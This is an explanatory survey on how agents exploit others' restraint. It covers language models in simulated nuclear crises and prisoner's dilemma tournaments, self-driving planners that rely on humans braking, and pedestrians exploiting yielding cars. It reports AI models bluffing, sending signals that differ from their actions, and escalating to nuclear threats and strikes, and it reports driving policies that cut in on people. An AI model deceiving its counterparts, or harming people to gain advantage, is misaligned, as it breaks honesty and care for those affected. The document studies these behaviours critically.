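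In the standoff scenario, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, which Claude interpreted as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. Claude predicted at most a demonstration nuclear test. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities (850) and won by knockout.

The regime survival game against Gemini shows how the accident rule affected the results. The prompt told each side that its opponent meant to overthrow its government, and it set a deadline of 20 turns. GPT-5.2 had spent most of the game threatening more than it did. These were its last three turns:

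| Turn | Signal | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 175: move tactical nuclear weapons forward | 175: the same |
| 18 | 350: threaten a nuclear strike on enemy forces | 80: full conventional assault |
| 19 | 725: several tactical nuclear strikes | 725 chosen, raised by accident to 1000 |

On turn 17, GPT-5.2 did what it announced. On turn 18, it backed away from its threat, which added to its record of bluffing. On turn 19, Gemini pointed to the gap between GPT-5.2's statements and actions, forecast all-out conventional war (100) as its next move, and wrote, "We double down and call that bluff."

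GPT-5.2 was losing on territory, with one turn left after this one. It expected Gemini to expand its nuclear attack and chose several tactical strikes in reply, describing them as "strictly limited to military targets". Under the accident rule, any action at 125 or above has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going one to three steps further than the model chose. The chance is higher when the model has judged the risk of miscalculation to be higher. An accident took GPT-5.2's strikes three steps further, from 725 to 1000. Only the side that has an accident learns that it was one, so to Gemini it looked like a deliberate attack on its capital and population centres. The game ended there, and it is unclear whether the strikes GPT-5.2 chose would have been enough.

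In one other game, also against Gemini, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950), but an accident raised it to strategic nuclear war (1000). Gemini had written that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide a real attack, but it still forecast only a threat. Gemini was the only model to choose strategic nuclear war deliberately.

Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation, but he leaves open whether it did so on purpose. Its signal on turn 19 was honest, and its stated reasons were about matching an expected attack, not surprising Gemini. The result resembles the Learned Deviator's late betrayal in Diplomacy, but GPT-5.2 broke no agreement. GPT-5.2 benefited because Gemini wrongly expected it to hold back and was unprepared. It didn't exploit Gemini's restraint in the strict sense, because no norm had kept Gemini from preparing.

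### Objections to the design

The most serious objection is that the game doesn't reward peace. One side's gain in territory is the other's loss, so mutual restraint gives the two sides no combined gain, as it would in the prisoner's dilemma or in a real truce, which spares both sides casualties. Commenters raised this in *Shall we play a game?*, a 2026 thread started by the user nick238 on the forum Hacker News, and also objected that the game treats mutual destruction as no worse than an ordinary defeat. A senior researcher at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, also questioned whether the design encouraged escalation, according to the news report *AI goes nuclear* (2026).

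Once either side has used a tactical nuclear weapon, the scoring also counts a threat against cities as 850, which gains more ground than several actual nuclear strikes at 725. Claude's highest action was 850 in 10 of its 14 appearances. Payne sees this as a limit Claude set for itself, to threaten cities but not destroy them, though stopping at 850 also gained Claude a lot of ground.

The prompts also pushed the models toward escalation. The regime survival prompt said that the nuclear taboo exists for good reason, but that "all options must be considered" when the alternative is national annihilation. The first-strike prompt told the models that failing to attack first meant certain destruction. We don't know how people would have played under these instructions, because Payne had no human players for comparison.

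The blogger skyresearch makes this complaint in *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*. skyresearch also objects that the prompt required a signal and a separate action on every turn, and that Payne then described the gaps between them as deception. The design does encourage such gaps, but models also produce them when nobody asks for a signal. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player strategy game in which messages are optional, models announced only 14 per cent of their missile silo builds and often sent calm messages about the economy while preparing an attack.

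A reputation for restraint can also be useful under other rules. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI. A rival that fears how the state will use it may attack first, so the state tries to prove its restraint, for example by limiting its own options. If the rival is convinced, both avoid a war. In Payne's game, by contrast, a rival convinced that GPT-5.2 would hold back had no reason to hold back itself.

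### Other tests of the same tendencies

Payne warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. GPT-5.2 played four open-ended games against other models, three of them against the same opponent. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put questions about nuclear policy to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and asked each question five times. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases, which gives an idea of how much chance could affect Payne's results.

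The models also seemed far more cautious in that study. They chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of their answers on escalation, although they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. In Payne's tournament, 95 per cent of games included tactical nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation and kept no score, so a rival could not gain ground while a model held back. When they added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear threats or use 4.2 percentage points more often. That change was much smaller than its reversal in Payne's deadline games, but the added sentences set no deadline.

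Framing had a larger effect in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland. The eight models it tested escalated in 10.7 per cent of cases at baseline and in 28.6 per cent when the scenario stressed coercion.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models each advised a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a crisis against a rival that had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate. GPT-5.2 chose to launch in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, even when its side was already certain to win. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in that situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one.

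A defenceless rival isn't holding back, so launching on it doesn't exploit restraint. But the result matters for Payne's findings because it makes it hard to describe GPT-5.2 as restrained in general. In Touchent's prompt, the leadership expected to win, the round was the final one and retaliation was impossible. These conditions are closer to Payne's deadline games than to his open-ended ones, so the two studies may be compatible. Neither shows what GPT-5.2 or its successors would do in a crisis with different rules.

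### Gemini and the cooperators

An earlier study, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), tested exploitation in a game that does reward mutual restraint, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In seven tournaments using Axelrod's payoffs, language models from Google, OpenAI and, in one tournament, Anthropic played against one another and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The models made nearly 32,000 decisions and gave a written reason for each. After each of five phases, successful strategies gained copies and weak ones lost them.

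The researchers varied the chance that a match would end after each round and told the models that chance. A 10 per cent chance matches the discount factor of 0.9 in the earlier arithmetic, where cooperating with a partner who retaliates forever is worth more than defecting. With a 75 per cent chance, defecting against the same partner is worth about 5.3, compared with 4 for cooperating.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less as the chance of the match ending rose. It cooperated in 85 per cent of its moves when that chance was 10 per cent, 77 per cent when it was 25 per cent and 2 per cent when it was 75 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did the opposite and cooperated in 96 per cent of its moves in the shortest matches. It started that tournament with two copies out of 24 and had none by the third phase, while Gemini grew from two copies to 16. By then the only other survivor was a version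 of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection. With no cooperators left to exploit, the survivors were earning about 1 point a round from each other.

A more direct sign of exploitation is how often a model returns to cooperation after successfully defecting against a cooperating partner. In matches with a 25 per cent chance of ending each round, Gemini did so 13 per cent of the time and GPT-4o-mini 56 per cent. In a tournament with a 10 per cent chance of ending, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku did so 65 per cent of the time and was also the most likely to forgive a partner who had exploited it. Claude still grew from four copies to five, because all three language models cooperated in more than 90 per cent of their moves. Gemini ended with six copies and OpenAI's model with three.

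Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, used small models that are now old, and told them to maximize their total score. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), which describes a similar tournament, warns that such instructions heavily influence how a model plays.

Payne sees striking parallels between these playing styles and those in the nuclear crises. Gemini was aggressive in both, but Claude went from the most forgiving player to what Payne calls a "calculating hawk" in the crises. Among the OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini cooperated most when a match was likely to end immediately, whereas GPT-5.2 held back in the open-ended crises and escalated when time was running out.

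## Self-driving planners that count on other drivers to brake

Like the models in the simulated crises, some self-driving car software predicts how others will react to each move it might make before it chooses one. If the driver in the next car is likely to brake, cutting in can look like the best plan.

### Planning around the other driver's response

Traditional planners predict where other cars will go and then stay out of their way. This is safe but timid, because a planner that expects every car to hold its course will find few gaps in dense traffic. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, started from the fact that other drivers also react to the car, and built a planner that makes use of their reactions. In effect, it works like this:

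1. It takes a candidate plan, u_R, which is a short series of steering and acceleration commands (R stands for robot).
2. It predicts the human's best response, u_H*(u_R), meaning the actions that would bring the human the most reward if the car carried out that plan.
3. It scores the combined outcome by the car's own reward, R_R.
4. It compares plans in this way and picks the one with the highest score.

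In symbols, the planner looks for the u_R that maximizes R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R)).

Step 2 requires an estimate of what the human wants. The researchers recorded people in a driving simulator and assumed that each driver maximizes a weighted sum of features, such as distance to other cars and to the edges of the road. They then looked for the weights that best explained how people drove. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh describes the result as a leader–follower game, in which the car moves first and the human adapts.

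A poster by Sadigh and colleagues compares the two approaches in a lane change. The car merges behind the human driver when its planner treats them as a moving obstacle, but merges ahead and counts on them to brake when it predicts their response. Nobody programmed the car to cut in; it does so because its reward is higher if it gets into the lane sooner, and the planner predicts that the human will brake rather than crash.

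Inching forward has a similar origin. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues let the planner choose actions that reveal what kind of driver it is dealing with, so the car creeps forward at an intersection to find out whether it can go. An attentive driver will probably slow down and a distracted one may not, so the reaction helps the planner tell them apart. The probing strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma worked in much the same way.

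Under the removal test, the gain from cutting in depends on the human braking, because the cars would crash if the human held course. But most people brake mainly to protect themselves, as in the game of chicken. They show restraint only if they could safely have closed the gap earlier, or could retaliate afterwards, but don't because of courtesy or the rules of the road. The planner doesn't distinguish between these motives. It also treats yielding as unconditional, since the modelled human only reacts to the car and never tries to discourage it from cutting in again.

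This kind of planning has a reasonable defence. Human drivers also nudge into a lane and expect others to make room, and some of the planner's tricks help the other person. At a four-way stop, for example, the car backed up slightly to get the human to go first. Sadigh calls the resulting plans "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". Merging in heavy traffic would be hard without relying on other drivers to react. But a planner that optimises only its own safety and progress gives no weight to how hard the other driver has to brake.

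### Putting a price on inconvenience

In *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), Sun, Zhan and colleagues observed that as planners got better at predicting people, cars went from being too conservative to cutting people off. They tried to fix this by changing what the car optimizes. One of them, Anca Dragan, had also worked on the 2016 planner.

Their planner minimizes costs instead of maximizing rewards, so lower numbers are better. The car's total cost is

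C = C_self + λ C_court.

C_self is the selfish cost, which covers the car's own safety, speed, comfort and distance from its goal. C_court is the courtesy term, and λ, which can be zero or any positive number, sets how much the courtesy term counts. The courtesy term is

C_court = max(0, C_H − C_alt),

where C_H is the human's cost under the car's plan and C_alt is the lowest cost the human could have achieved in some baseline situation.

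The planner could have added the human's whole cost to its own. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) did something close to this in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, with a "selfishness factor" that sets how much weight the car gives the other driver's reward. Sun and colleagues object that this would penalize a car for costs it didn't cause, such as a delay due to somebody else, and might make it too cautious. Subtracting a baseline leaves only the inconvenience that the car adds. The term can't fall below zero, so the planner gets no reward for making the human better off than in the baseline. Sun and colleagues justify this by the finding that people feel losses more strongly than gains.

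As an example, suppose that cutting in costs the car 3 and raises the human's cost by 4, while merging behind costs the car 5 and the human nothing. The total costs are then 3 + 4λ for cutting in and 5 for merging behind:

| λ | Cutting in | Merging behind | The car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | Cuts in |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5 | Cuts in |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 1 | 7 | 5 | Merges behind |

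The car gives way when λ is greater than the car's saving from cutting in divided by the human's added cost, which here is 2/4, or 0.5. At λ = 1 the car weighs the human's costs equally with its own, but a car with more to lose by waiting will still cut in. If merging behind cost it 11, for instance, it would give way only when λ was above 2.

### The choice of baseline

How courteous the car is also depends on what C_alt assumes. Sun and colleagues consider three baselines:

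- **The car is absent.** The human has the road to themselves, as far as this car is concerned.
- **The car is fully helpful.** It does whatever would reduce the human's cost most, such as braking to let the human in or even blocking other traffic.
- **The car continues as before.** It repeats its last action, for example by keeping its speed, and the human makes the best of it.

The third baseline is meant to be fairer to the car, because it may be carrying a passenger who needs to get somewhere. In many situations, all three baselines give the same result. For example, when the car is planning to change into the human's lane, the human's best case is to drive on undisturbed, whether the car is absent, helpful or still in its own lane.

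The baselines lead to different behavior when a human wants to turn right and the car is coming straight on from the left. Suppose the human's cost is 1 if they can turn at once and 5 if they have to slow down and let the car pass. With either of the first two baselines, C_alt is 1, so going first adds 4λ to the car's cost. If λ is large enough, the car brakes and lets the human turn. With the third baseline, C_alt is 5 because the car was going to keep its speed anyway, so the courtesy term is zero. The car then goes first however large λ is, because braking would only raise its selfish cost. The car behaved this way in simulations by Sun and colleagues.

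The formula has no term for right of way, so the baseline has to account for it. The third baseline in effect gives priority to whoever is already moving, which may or may not match the traffic rules. It could also reward the planner for inching forward. The planner recalculates this baseline at every step from the car's previous action, so once the car has begun to edge into a gap, the baseline includes further edging. This raises the human's baseline cost, which lowers the penalty for finishing the manoeuvre. The first two baselines don't have this problem because they never take the car's own encroachment as given.

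### Merging and turning left

Sun and colleagues tested the courtesy term in a one-tenth-scale simulation with a speed limit of 1 metre per second. The planner computed its actions ten steps ahead, with each step lasting 0.1 seconds.

In one lane change, both cars started at 0.85 metres per second. With no courtesy term, the self-driving car merged just in front of the human, who had to brake. With a moderate λ it left a larger gap, and with a high λ the gap was big enough for the human to keep their speed. The car merged ahead in all three cases. When both cars started at 0.9 metres per second, the car without the courtesy term accelerated and squeezed in front of the human, while the car with it slowed down and merged behind.

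In the left-turn simulation, the self-driving car had to turn across the path of a human driving straight through an intersection. The selfish car turned immediately and forced the human to brake. The courteous car waited in the middle of the intersection until the human had passed.

A high λ can make the car behave oddly. In another simulation, an obstacle forced the car to borrow the oncoming lane, where a human was approaching and another vehicle was waiting behind the car. With the fully helpful baseline, the car backed up to block the vehicle behind it until the human had gone by. Its courtesy applied only to the human, so it inconvenienced the vehicle behind.

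The human in these simulations was a model, and the car had access to its cost function. The simulations show how the courtesy term changes the car's plans, not whether real drivers would find the car considerate. Sun and colleagues also used recordings of real drivers making 153 lane changes on a Californian motorway. They fitted two cost functions, one with a courtesy term and one without, to 100 of the lane changes, then used each to plan the other 53. The plans with the courtesy term were closer to what the drivers had done and left more room for the car behind. This suggests that people don't usually take every gap they could force open.

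Fitting λ to recordings would make a car about as courteous as the average driver, and Sun and colleagues are not sure we want that. They leave open how to set λ and how to be courteous to many people at once.

### Looking for drivers who will yield

Later planners also estimate which drivers will make room. *Interaction-Aware Behavior Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Validated with Real Traffic Data* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses a classifier trained on recorded merges to estimate how likely the car behind the gap is to yield, based on information such as positions and speeds. If the estimate is above 0.85, the planner treats the driver as yielding and predicts their acceleration on that basis.

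The planner's reward penalizes a collision by 1,000,000 and being in the wrong lane by 10,000, with smaller penalties for the wrong speed and uncomfortable movements. It has no penalty for inconveniencing the other driver, even though one of its designers was the courtesy paper's lead author. Estimating who will yield makes merging safer because the car can avoid pulling out in front of somebody who won't brake. But it also leads the car to merge in front of considerate drivers, much as the Q-learners that could choose their partners learned to pick cooperators and defect on them.

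This approach is still common. The survey of game-theoretic planners in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) describes merging from a ramp as a case where the car must estimate other drivers' willingness to yield before its lane runs out.

### Learning to drive among copies

Many recent driving policies have no explicit model of a human. They learn through self-play, in which one policy controls all the cars in a simulation and improves through reinforcement learning. Plus (2026), a self-driving truck company, says it trains its software this way and checks each proposed path for collisions before the truck follows it.

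Self-play changes the incentive to force a way in, because the policy drives among copies of itself that are also learning, whereas Sadigh's planner faces a modelled human who always gives way to avoid a crash. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy at Apple on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Each car optimized only its own reward, which covered reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, staying in lane, obeying red lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. The reward weights varied at random from car to car, and no car could observe another's weights.

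The cars learned zipper merges, in which two lanes take turns, although nothing in that list rewards letting others in. The random weights may help explain this. Some cars had low weights on following the rules, so a car that relied on every other car to yield would sometimes have been wrong. An exploiter that can't tell which partners will retaliate has the same problem.

A simpler reward produced more aggressive driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave each car only +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The resulting policy drove through narrow gaps and cut in. Because training discounts later rewards, a car also gains by arriving as early as possible, whereas most people are content to arrive on time.

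The researchers then added a penalty for departing from a second policy that had learned to imitate people. The Diplomacy agent Diplodocus was trained with a similar penalty. With only 30 minutes of recorded human driving, the cars learned to keep longer distances, avoid cutting in and yield at intersections. Their average episode length rose from 38 steps to 64, or from about 3.8 seconds to 6.4. In tests among recorded human traffic, the share of runs with an at-fault collision fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent. *SPACeR* (2025) describes a related method in which a large model of human driving supplies part of the reward.

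### Do these policies rely on others to yield?

Testing a policy among recorded cars, which can't brake for anybody, doesn't isolate how much it relies on other drivers to brake. Some recorded cars drive into the policy's car from behind, and both policies were meeting unfamiliar partners. The aggressive policy collided in 1.0 per cent of runs with its own copies and 2.7 per cent with recorded traffic, but the more considerate policy's rate rose more steeply, from 0.2 to 2.0 per cent.

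In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern using a benchmark that tests a planner in several kinds of traffic. A self-play policy with a simple reward almost never caused a collision with its copies, but its collision rate was about ten times as high with rule-based cars that mainly react to the vehicle in front. They conclude that the policy had overfitted to its training partners. The policy may have relied on its copies to make way, but the experiment can't distinguish that from simple unfamiliarity with the rule-based cars.

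Assertive driving raised scores in difficult traffic. In the thousand scenarios with the most interaction, the self-play policy scored between 37 and 59 out of 100, depending on the traffic around it, while a careful rule-based planner scored between 8 and 30. In ordinary scenarios, the two were roughly level. The benchmark gives no points for a run in which the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. It scores other runs on comfort and lane position, with no deduction for making other cars brake.

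Cautious traffic wasn't easier to exploit, though. All five planners that Distelzweig and colleagues tested scored lower among cautious cars than among aggressive ones. The cautious cars drove slowly, kept wide gaps and often blocked the way.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on who yields. The researchers trained driving policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy them. The reward covers waypoints, collisions, road edges, red lights, comfort, lane position and continued movement, but has no term for yielding. They then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road, timed so that the two would collide if neither slowed down.

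The cars never collided, but in 59 per cent of cases the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter. So the cars had learned to settle who goes first without using the rule that people follow. On a real street, a car like this would sometimes pull out in front of somebody with the right of way and depend on them to brake. It would also sometimes stop for people who should wait for it.

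Sisask and colleagues say that one fault of their policies is relying too much on other vehicles to cooperate. In 11 per cent of the 56 failures they reviewed on another benchmark, the car moved into an occupied lane and the vehicle there hit it. They would like to reward proper yielding, but they haven't found a general way to compute whether a car yielded at a stop line. The courtesy term avoids that problem by measuring the inconvenience to the other driver, but it requires a model of what that driver wants.

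Some self-play policies have the opposite fault and wait too long. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started from a policy that ran out of time in 23.1 per cent of interactive scenarios and caused a collision in 3.8 per cent. People can learn to take advantage of a car like this, so there are good reasons to make it bolder.

Wei and colleagues rewound each failed run to an earlier moment and replayed it in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. They compared each retry with a replay in the original style, and kept it only if the car reached its goal and no other vehicle crashed or left the road when it hadn't in the comparison, or did so earlier. The policy then learned to imitate the retries that succeeded a second time. After this training, it completed 45.9 per cent of the scenarios in which it had previously run out of time, compared with 4.9 per cent after the same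 amount of ordinary self-play. It also caused fewer collisions than it had at the start. Most of the improvement came from the bolder styles, since a version that used only aggressive retries did almost as well and one that used only cautious retries did much worse.

The check on other vehicles resembles the courtesy term because it compares their outcomes with a baseline and penalizes only harm above it. The baseline even favors the other vehicles, since the car usually gave way in the original run. But the check counts only crashes and cars that leave the road, so a retry can pass even if it succeeds because another driver brakes hard. Among retries with equally few of these accidents, the method prefers the one in which the car arrives soonest.

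## Pedestrians and drivers who take advantage of cars that always yield

So far, the car has gained when other people braked. But if its makers program it to always brake, and people know this, pedestrians can step out in front of it and drivers can take its turn at a junction with little risk to themselves.

In the extreme case, a robot makes little or no progress because its safety rules stop it whenever somebody is in the way. Engineers call this the freezing robot problem. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a car that does not always yield as a possible remedy.

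### Chicken at the crosswalk

An early analysis of the problem came from Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, who treated the meeting of a pedestrian and a car as a game of Chicken, with yielding in place of swerving. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, used these payoffs in an experiment, with the row player's points first:

| | Other player yields | Other player goes |
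|---|---|---|
| Player yields | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
| Player goes | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |

Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a player's best move depends on what the other player does. It is best to yield if the other goes and to go if the other yields. So a player who can convince the other that they won't yield wins.

Human drivers deter pedestrians without trying. A pedestrian can't rule out that the driver is drunk or distracted, and has far more to lose from a collision than the driver does. Millard-Ball (2016) pointed out in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that pedestrians therefore usually wait, even where they have the right of way. According to UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, the pedestrian in Millard-Ball's model yielded to a human driver but went first against a self-driving car.

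We can work out when waiting makes sense by measuring everything in seconds. Suppose that waiting costs a pedestrian 3 seconds, that avoiding a collision is worth 100 seconds to them, and that the car will fail to yield with probability p. Stepping out costs 100p on average, so the pedestrian should wait only if 100p is greater than 3, which means p is above 3 per cent. In general, the threshold is the cost of waiting divided by the cost of a collision:

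| Cost of a collision | Chance of not yielding above which waiting pays |
|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 3% |
| 10,000 seconds (nearly 3 hours) | 0.03% |
| 3 million seconds (about 5 weeks) | 1 in a million |

Most people would give up far more than 100 seconds to avoid being run over, so even a slight doubt about a driver is enough to make them wait. But if a car is known always to yield, p is zero and nobody needs to wait for it, however much they value their safety. The decision depends on the pedestrian's belief about p. Real self-driving cars can also fail to brake, so a cautious pedestrian may still wait.

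A pedestrian who steps out in the middle of a block, confident that the car will stop, is exploiting its restraint. The removal test gives the same result for a pedestrian on a marked crosswalk, who would also have to wait if cars no longer yielded, but that pedestrian takes only the priority that the rules assign to them. Human drivers often deny pedestrians this priority by being dangerous. Millard-Ball's prediction is therefore partly that pedestrians would be able to use a right they already have.

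Under the same prediction, pedestrians would cross wherever they liked, as long as the cars had room to brake, and cyclists would ride in the middle of the lane. Self-driving cars might also cut in front of one another, since each could count on the other to brake. In dense city centres, the cars would become so slow that people might walk or cycle instead.

Millard-Ball set this scenario in 2050, when self-driving cars are the norm. In today's mixed traffic, a pedestrian who steps out in front of a self-driving car may still encounter a human driver in the next lane. The analysis also relies on a model rather than observations of real crossings.

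### A car that sometimes refuses

Soni and Fox used Sequential Chicken, a version of the game that lets both sides revise their choices as they approach each other. It divides their paths into boxes and time into turns. On each turn, the pedestrian and the car simultaneously choose to move one box (slow) or two boxes (fast). Both try to pass the point where their paths cross as soon as possible, and both receive a penalty, U_crash, if they reach it at the same time.

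Let y and x be the number of boxes that the car and the pedestrian still have to cover. Their choices lead to one of four new positions:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Car slow | y − 1, x − 1 | y − 1, x − 2 |
| Car fast | y − 2, x − 1 | y − 2, x − 2 |

The value of a position is what each side can expect from that point on if both play their best replies to each other. The model calculates this value by working backwards, one turn at a time, from the crossing point, where the outcome is known.

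In the solution, the pedestrian and the car each choose partly at random whether to slow down. The chance that each will slow down on a given turn rises towards one half as they get closer, but they may still meet without either having yielded. As soon as only one of them slows down, the contest ends and the other goes first. The pedestrian has a reason to yield because there is still a small chance that the car won't.

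The researchers put this program into OpenPodcar2, a small self-driving vehicle that carries one passenger, and set U_crash at 100 seconds. They asked 27 people to cross its path 20 times each. Because the number of crossings was fixed, people could finish sooner by not giving way.

The vehicle's planner did not treat pedestrians as obstacles, since otherwise it would have stopped for them. Safety depended on the experimenter in the passenger seat, who held down a handle and could cut the power by letting go. Participants were told that the experimenter would stop a crossing if they were in danger, and that the crossing would then count as failed.

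Soni and Fox recorded 572 contested moments, in which the pedestrian and the car would have collided if both had kept their speed. One crossing could include several such moments. Pedestrians eventually won 57 per cent of them. We can't infer from this figure who would win on a street, because the experimenter moved the car's starting point closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss. This kept the contests close, as intended, but also pushed the result towards an even split.

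The timing of people's yielding is more informative. Hardly anybody had yielded at 4 metres from the collision point, but if the car hadn't yielded first, nearly everybody had by the time they reached it. The model reproduced this pattern well, but only with a crash penalty (U_crash) of 3 seconds. Soni and Fox would expect people to value avoiding a real collision at something like millions of seconds. A 3-second penalty can still make people yield in this game because slowing down for one turn delays them by only about half a second.

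The low speeds probably explain much of the gap. The car moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and people had to put one foot on every tile, which slowed them to less than a third of normal walking pace. A collision would have been very unlikely to hurt anybody. Soni and Fox also suggest that people may have been avoiding the discomfort of a near miss rather than an impact. The model can't separate the two, because it applies the same penalty whenever both sides are in the same box.

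The experimenter had to make three emergency stops. Afterwards, the people involved all said that they had deliberately tested the operator and wouldn't have behaved so aggressively if the car had had no operator. They had worked out that the operator would always stop the car even if it didn't yield by itself, so the threat that it might not yield didn't deter them.

The experiment shows that people respond roughly as the model predicts to a car that may not yield, at least at very low speeds. It doesn't show that the risk of the car not yielding prevents freezing, because the experiment didn't include a car that always yielded for comparison.

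### People feel less guilty about exploiting a machine

Pedestrians and drivers might show a self-driving car less consideration than a human driver, even if it yields just as often. In nine online experiments, Karpus and colleagues had people play one-off games for small sums of money against either another person or an AI. In the main experiments, the AI cooperated as often as people did, and the researchers told participants it was being developed to reason similarly to humans.

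In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. In the Reciprocity game, the players pass the decision back and forth, and the second player gains nothing by passing it back except the chance to be kind. The first player can then split the reward or keep all of it.

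These are the shares of people who cooperated:

| Game | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity (last decision) | 43% | 22% |

Mistrust doesn't explain the difference. In the Trust game, 83 per cent of the second players expected the AI to cooperate and 79 per cent expected a human to, and they knew the AI had cooperated before they made their own choice. In the Stag Hunt, where defecting against a cooperator costs the defector points, the small difference was not statistically significant, so people don't seem to have been simply trying to beat the machine. They cooperated less with the AI when they could gain by defecting, and in the Reciprocity game they felt less guilty about exploiting it than about exploiting a person.

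The result for Chicken, the game closest to a crossing, is less robust than the result for Trust. When Karpus and colleagues reran both games with a different description of the AI, people still exploited it in Trust, but more of them cooperated in Chicken. They attribute this partly to greater caution during the pandemic. The worst outcome in their Chicken game was also a payoff of zero, which represents a collision poorly.

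The effect may depend on where people live. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan, who played the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, with the earlier American participants. In the Trust game, 56 per cent of the Japanese second players cooperated with an AI and 66 per cent with a human. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two rates were nearly identical. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese players who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, and Americans at 0.7.

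The Japanese study was too small to rule out a modest tendency to exploit AI there as well. It had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed. There is better evidence that the tendency is weaker in Japan than in the United States, though it comes mainly from the Trust game. Karpus and colleagues speculate that robotaxis will catch on in Tokyo before New York.

In traffic, this means that people have less reason to fear a self-driving car and may also feel less bad about taking its turn. In the experiments, the AI's points usually benefited nobody, whereas a robotaxi often has a passenger who loses time. Other research that Karpus and colleagues cite found that people share more with a computer when a human gets the money. People may therefore take advantage of an occupied car less often than an empty one.

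Ophelia Deroy, the senior researcher on the 2021 study, warned in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that self-driving cars will cause traffic jams at the side of the road if nobody lets them in.

### Waymo becomes "confidently assertive"

Some drivers admit to exploiting Waymo's robotaxis. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* quotes a video by Riley Rojas, who says she goes first at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, because "I know that automatic car is gonna stop". This works only because the car yields. One video doesn't show how common the habit is. Other people in the same article complain that Waymo's cars have become more aggressive and run stop signs.

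Waymo's cars began driving differently in 2025. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that they used to let others go first at stop signs and let people in. One regular passenger avoided taking them to downtown San Francisco after getting stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now finds they handle the area as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass uncomfortably close to other cars.

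Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco because the city is so busy, and that cars become disruptive when they are too passive. He gave a delivery truck blocking the lane as an example of the trade-offs. The rules forbid both crossing a double yellow line and obstructing traffic, and the cars now go around the truck as a human would.

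None of these reasons is that people take advantage of the cars. Bindley compares Waymo's cars to a nice guy who is tired of being taken advantage of, but the comparison is her own. A car can also go around a parked truck without threatening anybody, so at least some of the freezing came from rigid rule-following rather than exploitation.

In some of the new behavior, the car takes advantage of other people's restraint. Bindley reports that at a four-way stop, one Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, which works only if the drivers whose turn it is hold back. One pedestrian said that a car accelerated as soon as he had passed its front. The courtesy term would have penalized a planner for inconveniencing those people. Police in San Bruno also stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn, but at the time they couldn't ticket a car without a driver.

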